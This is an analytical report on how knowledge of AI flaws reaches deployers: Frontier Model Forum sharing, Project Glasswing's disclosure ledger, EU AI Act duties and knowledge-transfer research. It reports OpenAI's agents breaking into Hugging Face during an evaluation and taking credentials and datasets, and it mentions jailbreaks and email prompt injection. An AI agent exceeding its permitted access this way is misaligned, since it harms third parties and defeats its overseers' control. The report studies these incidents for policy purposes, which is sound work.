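| Deployer to developer | Errors and attacks that turn up in use | Other deployers, unless the developer passes the news on |

The Frontier Model Forum runs the most formal exchange between developers. Its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025, and the Forum has piloted sharing among six of them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes the scope as deliberately narrow. Members can share flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. A jailbreak that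 worked on the clinics' assistant would qualify, but a tendency to underrate headaches probably would not, because the Forum wants to concentrate on the most serious risks distinctive to frontier AI.

The Forum also limits members to nine permitted uses of the information, including testing models, improving safeguards and finding weaknesses in their own systems. Warning customers is not on the list. The clinics may still benefit without knowing it, for example if Amazon learns of a new jailbreak from OpenAI and adjusts the filters on Bedrock. According to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum reports that this has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no figures. It plans to admit other frontier developers and to distribute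 more safety tools beyond its membership.

Three of the members have since begun to work together more closely. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been discussing safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Coordination between competitors can break antitrust law. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver, but two US senators have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data.

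The three companies have also discussed a standards body that would test advanced models before release. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, says that outside testing would need other things to be effective, including channels for telling the relevant outsiders when a model fails a safety check. Without such channels, a hospital using the models could remain unaware of failures that the developers had learned about from one another.

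### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's largest effort to share urgent knowledge with selected partners concerns flaws in ordinary software, such as browsers and operating systems, rather than in AI models. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting these flaws that Anthropic decided against a general release. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

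On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was meant to let them repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set loose terms for sharing. Partners would exchange information and best practices "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

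In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

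The clinics would never qualify, but the company that makes their patient-records software might, and the clinics would then benefit from its fixes. They might have trouble finding out whether the company had joined, because Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). In October, Anthropic moved existing members into a wider programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for.

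Anthropic published *Project Glasswing: An initial update* on 22 May, well within the 90 days it had promised. By then, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. The update gave only totals and a few examples, because publishing details of unfixed flaws would have endangered users. Anthropic advised other organisations to install security fixes faster, require more than a password at login and keep thorough logs, and admitted that none of this advice was new.

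The tools Anthropic released were more novel. They included instructions that partners had written for the model, a program that organises a search for flaws and sorts the results, and another that identifies an attacker's likely targets. Anthropic offered them on request to qualifying customers' security teams, so customers without a security team could not get them. A later change required less of customers. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic began using the newer Mythos 5 in August to scan its enterprise customers' code. These customers receive the findings and suggested fixes but cannot use the model directly, and a person still has to approve each fix.

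### What happened to the flaws Anthropic reported

Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of them volunteers. It records the reports in a public ledger, which makes this the only part of the project that outsiders can check. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, examined the ledger as it stood on 2 November 2026. His analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found only 217 flaws marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) says Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Since early September, Anthropic's total of possible flaws had grown by almost 12,000, but the number marked fixed had risen by only 15. Garrity said this looked like "a staggering failure". Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's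 request for comment by publication.

Anthropic's own dashboard gives a higher figure for the same date, with 629 flaws patched out of the 5,087 it had reported (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explained that Anthropic counts any reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while Garrity used the status shown in the ledger. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws by Garrity's count and about 12% by Anthropic's. In May, Coopersmith (2026) noted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that the dashboard showed 97 patched out of 1,596, or 6%. The proportion doubled in five months, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix also rose, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

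Both counts suggest that finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic agreed in May, describing the shortage of people to check, report and repair flaws as the bottleneck and saying that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It also gave two less worrying reasons for the low number of patches: many reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The first reason probably still applies to some extent, because more than half of the entries in the November ledger had appeared since early September.

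But some reports go unfixed because they are wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports by early November. He rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Sorting through reports like these takes time that he could have spent on repairs.

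The count also omits much of what Glasswing may have achieved, because it excludes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. A patch also protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic warns that its figure for patches does not show how many users have done so. The clinics' booking system could run for months on a database with a dangerous flaw that its maintainers had already fixed.

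Companies that scanned their own code seem to have fixed flaws faster than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its scanning product, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed to the fact that these customers can change their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. It did not publish how many flaws the product had found for these customers, so their rate of repair is unknown. Still, the difference is a reason to expect more fixes when a flaw is shared with an organisation that employs programmers and controls the code. The clinics do neither, so a detailed technical report would be of little use to them. They need their software firm to install the fix, or a short notice of which feature to switch off.

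### What other organisations learned from the Hugging Face break-in

During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident mattered to any organisation that ran agents, especially OpenAI's agents.

Hugging Face told the public first, on 16 July, days after the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no sign it had tampered with the public models. For a firm that had just downloaded one of those models, the last finding mattered most. Hugging Face also promised to contact affected parties directly.

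Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day but realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. For five days, therefore, a company that used OpenAI's agents could have read about the attack without learning that its own supplier was involved. OpenAI later reported that the intrusion had also involved accounts at four other services, according to *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a client alert from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

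More detailed accounts took longer. Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July, when OpenAI had offered only seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's technical report had appeared by late August, about six weeks after the break-in, so a company deciding in early August whether to give an agent access to its files had to do so without it.

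In its report, OpenAI said it would change its own operations by confining agents more tightly, running regular automated security tests, improving monitoring and centralising its incident response further. It also concluded that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. A careful deployer could conclude from this that it should monitor agents as closely in a trial as in live use. But deployers had to work out such lessons for themselves, because OpenAI stopped short of specific recommendations to help defenders strengthen their own governance of agents, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

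Others tried to fill the gap. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), Lauren Kornutick of the research firm Gartner advised companies to add controls according to the risk of each use, and to require an independent assessment when they buy AI. This advice is sensible, but she could have given it before July.

It is less clear that developers changed their own guidance to customers because of the incident. Anthropic, whose agents had also been involved in security incidents, responded partly by introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). This could help a clinic that cannot let its suppliers store patients' data, but the clinic would still need guidance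 on how to notice when its own agent is doing something it shouldn't.

### Why a deployer may not report a flaw

Deployers will be the first to see many failures, but each may see too few to recognise a problem. Suppose an assistant normally misses one urgent case in 500, and 40 clinic chains each handle 500 urgent cases a year. If a new version of the model triples the miss rate, each chain should expect three misses a year instead of one. But even at the old rate, a chain would have three or more misses in about 8% of years by chance, so a manager who noticed three could not be sure that anything had changed. Across all 40 chains, misses would rise from about 40 a year to about 120. Chance could not plausibly explain that increase, but nobody would see it unless the chains reported their misses to the same place.

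The clinics may also have nowhere obvious to report the problem. They deal with the software firm, and perhaps nobody there knows which developer trained the model. A large hospital group, by contrast, could mention the problem to an engineer working in its offices. Anthropic has a policy for reports from outside researchers, separate from its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which covers flaws it finds in other people's software. But a receptionist who has noticed something odd about headaches is unlikely to see herself as an outside researcher.

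Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the best evidence of a missed emergency is the patient's conversation. The clinics could remove her name, but details of her illness might still identify her, and removing those might make the error impossible to reproduce. The software firm's contracts may also forbid it to discuss one customer's problems with anyone else.

Fear of blame also discourages sharing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that firms share less when they expect it to lead to a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or an advantage for their competitors. Its warning is mainly about developers, but a small deployer has more to fear from a single lawsuit. If the clinics report that the assistant ranked a stroke too low, they may also have to admit that no nurse reviewed the ranking. That admission could help the patient's lawyer, and the clinics could lose access to the model for breaking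 the usage policy.

### Proposals for reporting flaws

Ordinary software has had ways to handle such reports for decades, and several proposals would adapt them to AI. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, makes three suggestions for general-purpose models. First, people who find flaws should use a standard report form, so that developers can reproduce and rank problems more easily. Second, developers should accept reports on a broad range of flaws, not only security holes, and promise not to take legal action against people who look for them in good faith. Third, developers and others affected by a flaw should receive reports of it through shared infrastructure. Sharing reports matters because an attack that works on one company's model sometimes works on another's, and because thousands of products may use the same model.

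The proposals were designed for outside researchers, and would help deployers in some ways more than others. A standard form and a central address would make it much easier for the clinics to report, but a promise not to sue researchers would do little for a clinic that mainly fears being sued by its own patients. American aviation offers a closer model. NASA, which does not regulate pilots, collects their reports of mistakes and removes identifying details, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can often avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for AI could protect the clinics from losing their account or being fined by a regulator, though it could not take away an injured patient's right to sue.

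A report is also useful only if the deployer has kept the right records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of an agent's failure into three types, which the clinics could easily confuse. If the assistant cancels the wrong appointment, the fault may lie in how the developer built or trained the system, in its surroundings (such as an email containing a prompt injection), or in its reasoning (such as misunderstanding a patient who wants to cancel only one of two bookings). To tell these apart, an investigator would need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools it used. The paper recommends that developers and deployers keep this information and give it to investigators on request. The clinics would therefore need to decide what to log before anything goes wrong, and agree with the software firm on who keeps the logs and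 for how long.

Easier reporting would bring in more reports, both good and bad. According to Cornelißen, curl's maintainers have accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts since late October, because they were receiving so many. A developer with millions of customers could receive far more, many of them about answers that someone disliked. It would need staff to sort the reports and a way to tell the clinics what happened to theirs. Otherwise, the clinics would have little reason to send another.

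## Legal duties to inform, and common standards

Most of what developers tell customers about the weaknesses of their models, including in safety guides and incident notices, is voluntary, and a usage policy mainly binds the customer. A law can make some of this sharing compulsory. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is the most ambitious attempt so far. It covers companies that offer AI in the EU wherever they are based, so if the clinics were in Ireland, it would apply to an American developer whose model their assistant used.

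Under the Act, the model developer informs the software firm, the software firm informs the clinics, and the clinics inform the patient. The developer has no general duty to inform the clinics directly, so the clinics may never learn of a weakness that the software firm misunderstands or leaves out.

### Who counts as a provider or a deployer

The Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than most writing about AI does. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition, defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. An organisation that puts an AI system into service under its own name is also a provider, even if it built the system only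 for itself.

The clinics are therefore deployers. The software firm is the provider of the assistant, and OpenAI or Google is the provider of the model inside it. A bank that builds a recruitment system for its own staff is both provider and deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) maps six main roles, including importers and distributors, and how a company can move from one to another.

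The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or triaging emergency patients, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The clinics' assistant could count as a triage system or a medical device, though the software firm might argue that it only arranges appointments.

A deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways, set out in *Article 25*, in the European Commission's edition:

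| What the deployer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already in use or on the market | The clinics rename the assistant after themselves, although their contract can leave the provider's obligations with the software firm |
| Makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | The clinics alter a triage assistant so that it also decides who needs surgery first |
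| Gives a system that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose | A manager sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants for a nursing job |

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and if it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Changing the clinics' opening hours would not count. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fine-tuning makes the software firm the provider of the underlying model only in exceptional cases.

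The manager with the chatbot is the most worrying example, because he could take on a provider's obligations without knowing it. The original provider has to help a new provider, and since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms could be enough, and the manager would then have to meet the obligations without that help.

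### From the model to the job applicant

Information passes first from a model's provider to the companies that build on the model. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to give these companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal obligations. An annex lists the minimum contents, such as the tasks the model is meant for, how to connect it to other software, and where its training data came from. The minimum does not include a failure rate for medical questions. The provider may protect its trade secrets. Many open-source models are exempt, but not those powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

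Most large developers handle this duty through the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. Its Model Documentation Form lists what a developer should record about a model and shows which entries are for regulators and which are for companies building on the model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused. Signatories also agree to answer requests for further information that companies building on their models need, normally within 14 days. The software firm could use this commitment to ask about headaches, but only if it knew they were relevant.

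*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* shows where information is lacking. Researchers at Italian universities worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo on an imagined system that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist, leaving the final choice to a recruiter. The researchers broke the Act's technical requirements into 94 items and wrote 488 questions to help a provider show that it has met them. At half an hour per question, one person would need about six working weeks to answer them all. The researchers have not yet tested the questions with users.

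| Link | What has to pass | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider to the company building the system | The model's capabilities and limitations, and how to connect it | The detailed account of its training and the reasons for its design, which go only to regulators |
| That company to the recruiters | The system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks, and how to supervise it | Why the model gave an applicant a particular score |
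| Recruiters to the applicant | The role AI played, and the main elements of the decision | The same reason, which the applicant may need in order to challenge the decision |

The second link is the instructions for use. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition, requires them to cover, among other things, accuracy, foreseeable risks to health or rights, and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. A clinic could therefore expect to read that its assistant underrates patients who apologise for wasting the doctor's time, if the software firm knew. The firm can learn this only by testing the assistant, since the model's documentation is unlikely to mention it.

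The last link is the right to an explanation. Suppose an applicant scores 62 out of 100 and misses the shortlist. The recruiter can tell her that AI scored her CV and that she fell below the cut-off, but she still won't know whether the score was fair. The company that built the system could remove a career break from her CV and rescore it several times. If the score rose to 74 every time, the break had probably counted against her. The company could run this test on a closed model, and with an open one it could also examine the model's internal workings. Even then, it might not get an explanation that an applicant could understand.

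The Act relies on contracts to fill some of these gaps. The company building a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported in April 2026 that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend this cooperation to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable, and the final text does both. A small firm still has to negotiate the agreement with a much larger one. The EU's AI Office may publish template contract terms to help, but it had published none when the recruitment paper was written.

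### What the law requires in December 2026

Most of this chain is not yet in force. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It cited delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will supervise the rules. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

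| Duty | Who owes it, and to whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Model provider, to companies building on the model | In force since August 2025, but models released before then have until August 2027 |
| AI literacy | Providers and deployers, to their own staff | In force since February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | System provider, to users | In force since August 2026 |
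| Written agreements and help for new providers | Suppliers, to the provider of a high-risk system | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Instructions for use | Provider of a high-risk system, to the deployer | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Explanation of a decision | Deployer, to the person affected | Little practical effect before December 2027, when the rules for the listed high-risk uses start |

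The Irish clinics' software firm is therefore already entitled to the model's documentation. It also has to design the assistant so that patients know they are writing to software, a duty that applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. But the clinics have no right under the Act to instructions that state the assistant's accuracy.

Organisations that use high-risk AI systems may not gain a legal right to instructions in 2027 either. A system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. But if a private clinic chain bought an unchanged assistant in 2029, the supplier might have no duty to provide instructions. Few AI products go that long without a major change, but the exemption would give a firm some reason to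 delay a safety improvement that would bring its product under the rules.

The AI literacy duty is the only duty in force that directly concerns whether a deployer's staff can use the information they are given. Until July, the Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. The measures must still take account of what staff already know, how they will use the system, and whom it affects, so a general video about chatbots would be a poor choice for a triage nurse. The clinics would probably comply if they gave her suitable training, even if she still could not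 spot a bad ranking afterwards.

The amendments also offer deployers some help. The Commission must publish practical examples of AI literacy measures, and the AI Office must produce a questionnaire for deployers who have to assess a system's effect on people's rights. By August 2027 each EU country must have at least one regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which firms can develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. The software firm might learn more by taking part in one than by filling in any form.

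### Reporting serious incidents to the authorities

The Act also requires some information to pass from users of AI to regulators. Serious incidents include those in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health. If the assistant ranked a stroke as routine and the patient was disabled because she waited, the incident would probably qualify. The clinics would have to tell the software firm, which would generally have 15 days after learning of the incident to report it to the national authority, or 10 if the patient died. If the assistant were a medical device, reports of harm to health would go through the existing system for such devices instead.

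A company that makes both the model and the high-risk system built on it usually reports to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the national authority. These duties depend on the classification of high-risk systems, so they too have little practical effect yet. Providers of the most powerful models already have to report serious incidents involving those models to the AI Office. In California, large frontier developers have had to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office since January 2026.

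Compulsory reports could reveal patterns that no single clinic chain would notice, but the authority would hear only about cases in which a patient was seriously harmed. If the assistant ranked three urgent cases too low and a nurse caught all three errors, the law would not require a report, although such near misses are among the most useful warnings. The duty to report also does not require the authority to warn other clinics, and California's office is due to publish only anonymised annual summaries.

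### What voluntary standards add

The Act establishes who must inform whom, but gives a small organisation little help in deciding what to do with the information. Voluntary standards are meant to provide that help. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, released in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions. An organisation sets policies and responsibilities ("govern"), works out where and how a system could do harm ("map"), tests for those harms ("measure"), and decides what to do about them ("manage").

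NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. It describes 12 risks, including reliance on suppliers' components that the buyer cannot properly examine, and suggests more than 200 actions. One is to test what an organisation would fall back on, including manual work, if a supplier's AI failed. The clinics could do this on a quiet morning by switching off the assistant and having the receptionists book appointments by telephone.

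ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. It covers how responsibilities are divided among the organisation, its suppliers and its customers, and what information users receive. Unlike NIST's framework, it is designed for certification by an outside auditor. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The clinics would learn from a certificate that an auditor had found the required processes in place, but not how many urgent cases the assistant misses.

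Neither document settles which company in a chain should do each task. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models* (2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's framework for developers of such models. It assigns each task to whichever company has the information and ability to do it. The model's developer would test whether the model helps people make weapons, and the software firm would test whether an email can make the assistant cancel appointments.

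The rule is sensible, and more useful to a contract lawyer than a general call for shared responsibility. It works less well when the organisation that has the information lacks the ability to use it. The clinics know which patients turned out to be seriously ill, but perhaps only the developer has people who could turn those records into a reliable test. They would have to work together, and the rule does not determine who would pay for the work.

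Standards give buyers and suppliers a common vocabulary, and a hospital group can write them into a contract without waiting for a new law. There is less evidence that standards make AI safer. When NIST released its framework, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work.

### What the White House accord asks of developers

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's information duties. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended), give oversight staff enough power, and prevent models from hacking into systems. They also accepted outside assessments and a board-level committee to review progress.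 Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen from developers.

These commitments concern how developers run their own companies. Duball describes no commitment to inform or assist customers, and no means of enforcement. Customers could still benefit indirectly. If the findings became public, a hospital group could ask a developer about any weakness the auditors had found. Better controls might also have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, and other companies would then not have had to check whether the attack affected them.

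### Whether a completed form helps its reader

A provider can meet a duty to disclose and still leave the recipient no better able to act. For example, the instructions for the clinics' assistant might include an accurate warning that it may underrate people who play down their symptoms. To use the warning, the clinics would have to find out how many of their patients do this, change how nurses check those cases, and test whether the change worked. They may have nobody who can do any of this. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that compulsory disclosure often fails because people do not read it, do not understand it, or cannot use it to make a better decision. They were writing mainly about consumers, but a clinic manager with a 60-page manual faces much the same problems.

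Even an expert reader might learn too little from a truthful form, because a system can behave differently in a new setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. It lost money at first, but did much better in Anthropic's offices after the company improved the models and oversight tools. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A report based only on the improved results in Anthropic's offices would have been accurate but misleading to the newspaper. The paper argues that agents widen the knowledge gap between providers and deployers, and that disclosure alone does not solve the problem of responsibility divided among many organisations.

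Defenders of disclosure can reply that others besides the deployer use the information. An auditor can compare a supplier's stated accuracy with its test records. A hospital group's purchasing department can reject a product that has no results for patients over 75. If the supplier then runs the tests, small clinics that buy the same product benefit too. Suppliers can also learn about their own products through the duty to disclose, because a firm that has to state an accuracy figure must first measure it.

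Test records and instructions can also be used as evidence in court. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that expressly cover software, including AI. In a claim over a product sold after that date, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the maker fails to do so. If the software firm knew that the assistant underrated apologetic patients and left this out of its instructions, an injured patient's lawyer could use the firm's test records against it. If the clinics ignored a warning in the instructions, the lawyer could use the instructions against the clinics.

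## What deployers still cannot do with what they receive

The clinics might fail to act on a warning in the assistant's instructions because they are careless, but they might also not understand it, or understand it and have nobody free to deal with it. Management researchers studied this problem in factories and laboratories decades before chatbots were sold, and found that organisations often fail to adopt knowledge from others even when both sides want the transfer to succeed.

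### Why know-how is hard to move

An organisation's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise the value of new information from outside, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) argues that this ability depends largely on what the organisation already knows about related subjects. It cites a study in which students who already knew another programming language learned LISP much more effectively than those who were new to programming. Similarly, a software firm that has spent years protecting web forms from malicious input will probably grasp prompt injection sooner than a clinic manager.

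People need repeated practice on related problems before they can solve new ones, so a short introduction does not make up for missing background. An organisation can instead rely on a gatekeeper, who follows outside developments and explains them to colleagues, but the colleagues still need some background to use the explanations. A single gatekeeper may also fail when a field changes fast and nobody can predict who will need which news. If the clinics gave this job to their IT manager, he might receive a notice about how patients describe pain and file it under "software updates", and the triage nurse would never see it.

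Cohen and Levinthal were writing about firms that innovate, which a chain of clinics mostly does not. Their argument is still worrying for the clinics, because they thought firms gain much of their absorptive capacity as a by-product of doing related work themselves. An organisation that buys all its AI ready-made saves money but may become a worse judge of what it buys.

The cost of transferring knowledge also depends on the sender and the recipient. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to transfer to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. He cites a 1977 study of 26 international technology transfers, in which the cost of passing on know-how averaged 19% of total project costs and reached 59% in one case. Those figures exclude equipment and blueprints, and both sides were cooperating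 fully.

Solving a problem can require several trips between maker and user, because makers typically know the technology and users know what they need. Von Hippel and a colleague studied 27 failures of circuit-board assembly machines. Engineers moved between the factory and their laboratory about twice per failure on average, and up to seven times, because they could not tell in advance which facts about the factory would matter. The clinics and their software firm are in a similar position. Receptionists shorten patients' messages before pasting them into the assistant, but neither the clinics nor the firm would think to mention this until somebody wondered why the assistant's rankings were worse on Mondays.

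Even divisions of the same company have trouble learning from each other. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) studied 122 attempts to transfer a best practice between units within eight companies, including Chevron and Rank Xerox. It used 271 questionnaires completed by the units that had the practice, the units meant to receive it and third parties. Managers tended to blame failed transfers on jealousy, low priority or resistance to change. In Szulanski's statistical model, the recipient's lack of absorptive capacity (the ability to take in and use new knowledge) mattered most, with a weight of 0.53, followed by uncertainty about why the practice worked (0.34) and a distant or laborious relationship between the two units (0.33). The recipient's lack of motivation had a weight of only 0.18.

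Szulanski's study was correlational and relied on participants' memories. It covered companies with strong incentives to share practices and included few transfers that had failed completely, so it may understate how much motivation matters elsewhere. A clinic chain that bought an assistant to save nurses' time, for example, has a reason not to look hard for errors, because dealing with them would use up the time saved. Still, the finding fits the toy makers whose safeguards failed even though they had good reason to make them work. Transfers between separate companies are probably harder than transfers between two divisions of Chevron, because separate companies face more confidentiality rules and legal obstacles.

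### Five ways to lose a warning

Suppose the developer finds that its model underestimates how ill patients are when they play down their symptoms, and the software firm passes this warning on to the clinics. The warning could still fail to protect anyone, for at least five reasons.

| Gap | What happens at the clinics | What would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Not understanding the advice | The manager reads about "reduced sensitivity to minimised presentations" and does not connect it with her patients | A longer document in the same language |
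| Lacking staff or money | She understands it, but no nurse has time to recheck those patients | A clearer explanation |
| Lacking local tests | A nurse has time, but nobody knows how often the error occurs at these clinics | The developer's average score |
| Lacking power over the supplier | The clinics measure the error and report it, and the software firm leaves the assistant as it is | More training for the nurse |
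| Failing to keep up with changes | The firm corrects the error, then moves to a new model that makes different ones | Last year's test results |

An organisation can have several of these gaps at once, and closing one may only reveal the next. Distinguishing them still matters, because a developer that sees customers ignoring its guidance may respond by publishing more, which at best helps with the first gap.

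### What downstream developers worry about and what they do

The software firm can lose a warning in the same ways before it reaches the clinics. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied people in the firm's position, who build software on models that others have trained. They interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each and surveyed 86. They also classified 874 incidents by type of failure, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI.

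The survey respondents rated the importance of eight safety concerns from 1 to 5. Many incidents involved more than one kind of failure, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Concern | Importance (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content in the data used for fine-tuning | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Data leaks and privacy breaches from the model | 4.55 | 2% |
| Unsafe content in the model's original training data | 4.52 | 0.5% |
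| Unsafe storage or transfer of data | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable output | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

Developers rated unintended use as the least important concern, yet it contributed to almost a third of the incidents. This category includes relying too heavily on software, such as letting it choose which employees to dismiss without human oversight. At the clinics, it would include a patient who treats the booking assistant as a doctor, and a receptionist who acts on its rankings before a nurse has seen them. In 15.1% of the incidents, people had used unreliable software in a way its makers did not intend.

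The mismatch is weaker evidence of neglect than it appears. All eight concerns scored above 4, so the average developer considered even unintended use very important. The database is also more likely to include failures that users can see, such as a car running a red light, than failures that the people affected may never discover, such as a patient's records leaking from a training set.

Developers' efforts to address their concerns varied more. On a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (a critical priority), they rated ensuring data quality 3.25, following security practices 3.24 and testing the model's safety 3.07. Documentation scored 2.93. Collecting users' feedback about safety came last, at 2.86, and about one respondent in eight never did it. Feedback is one of the few ways a firm can learn that people are using its product in ways it did not foresee, so the low score may help to explain why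 unintended use worried developers least.

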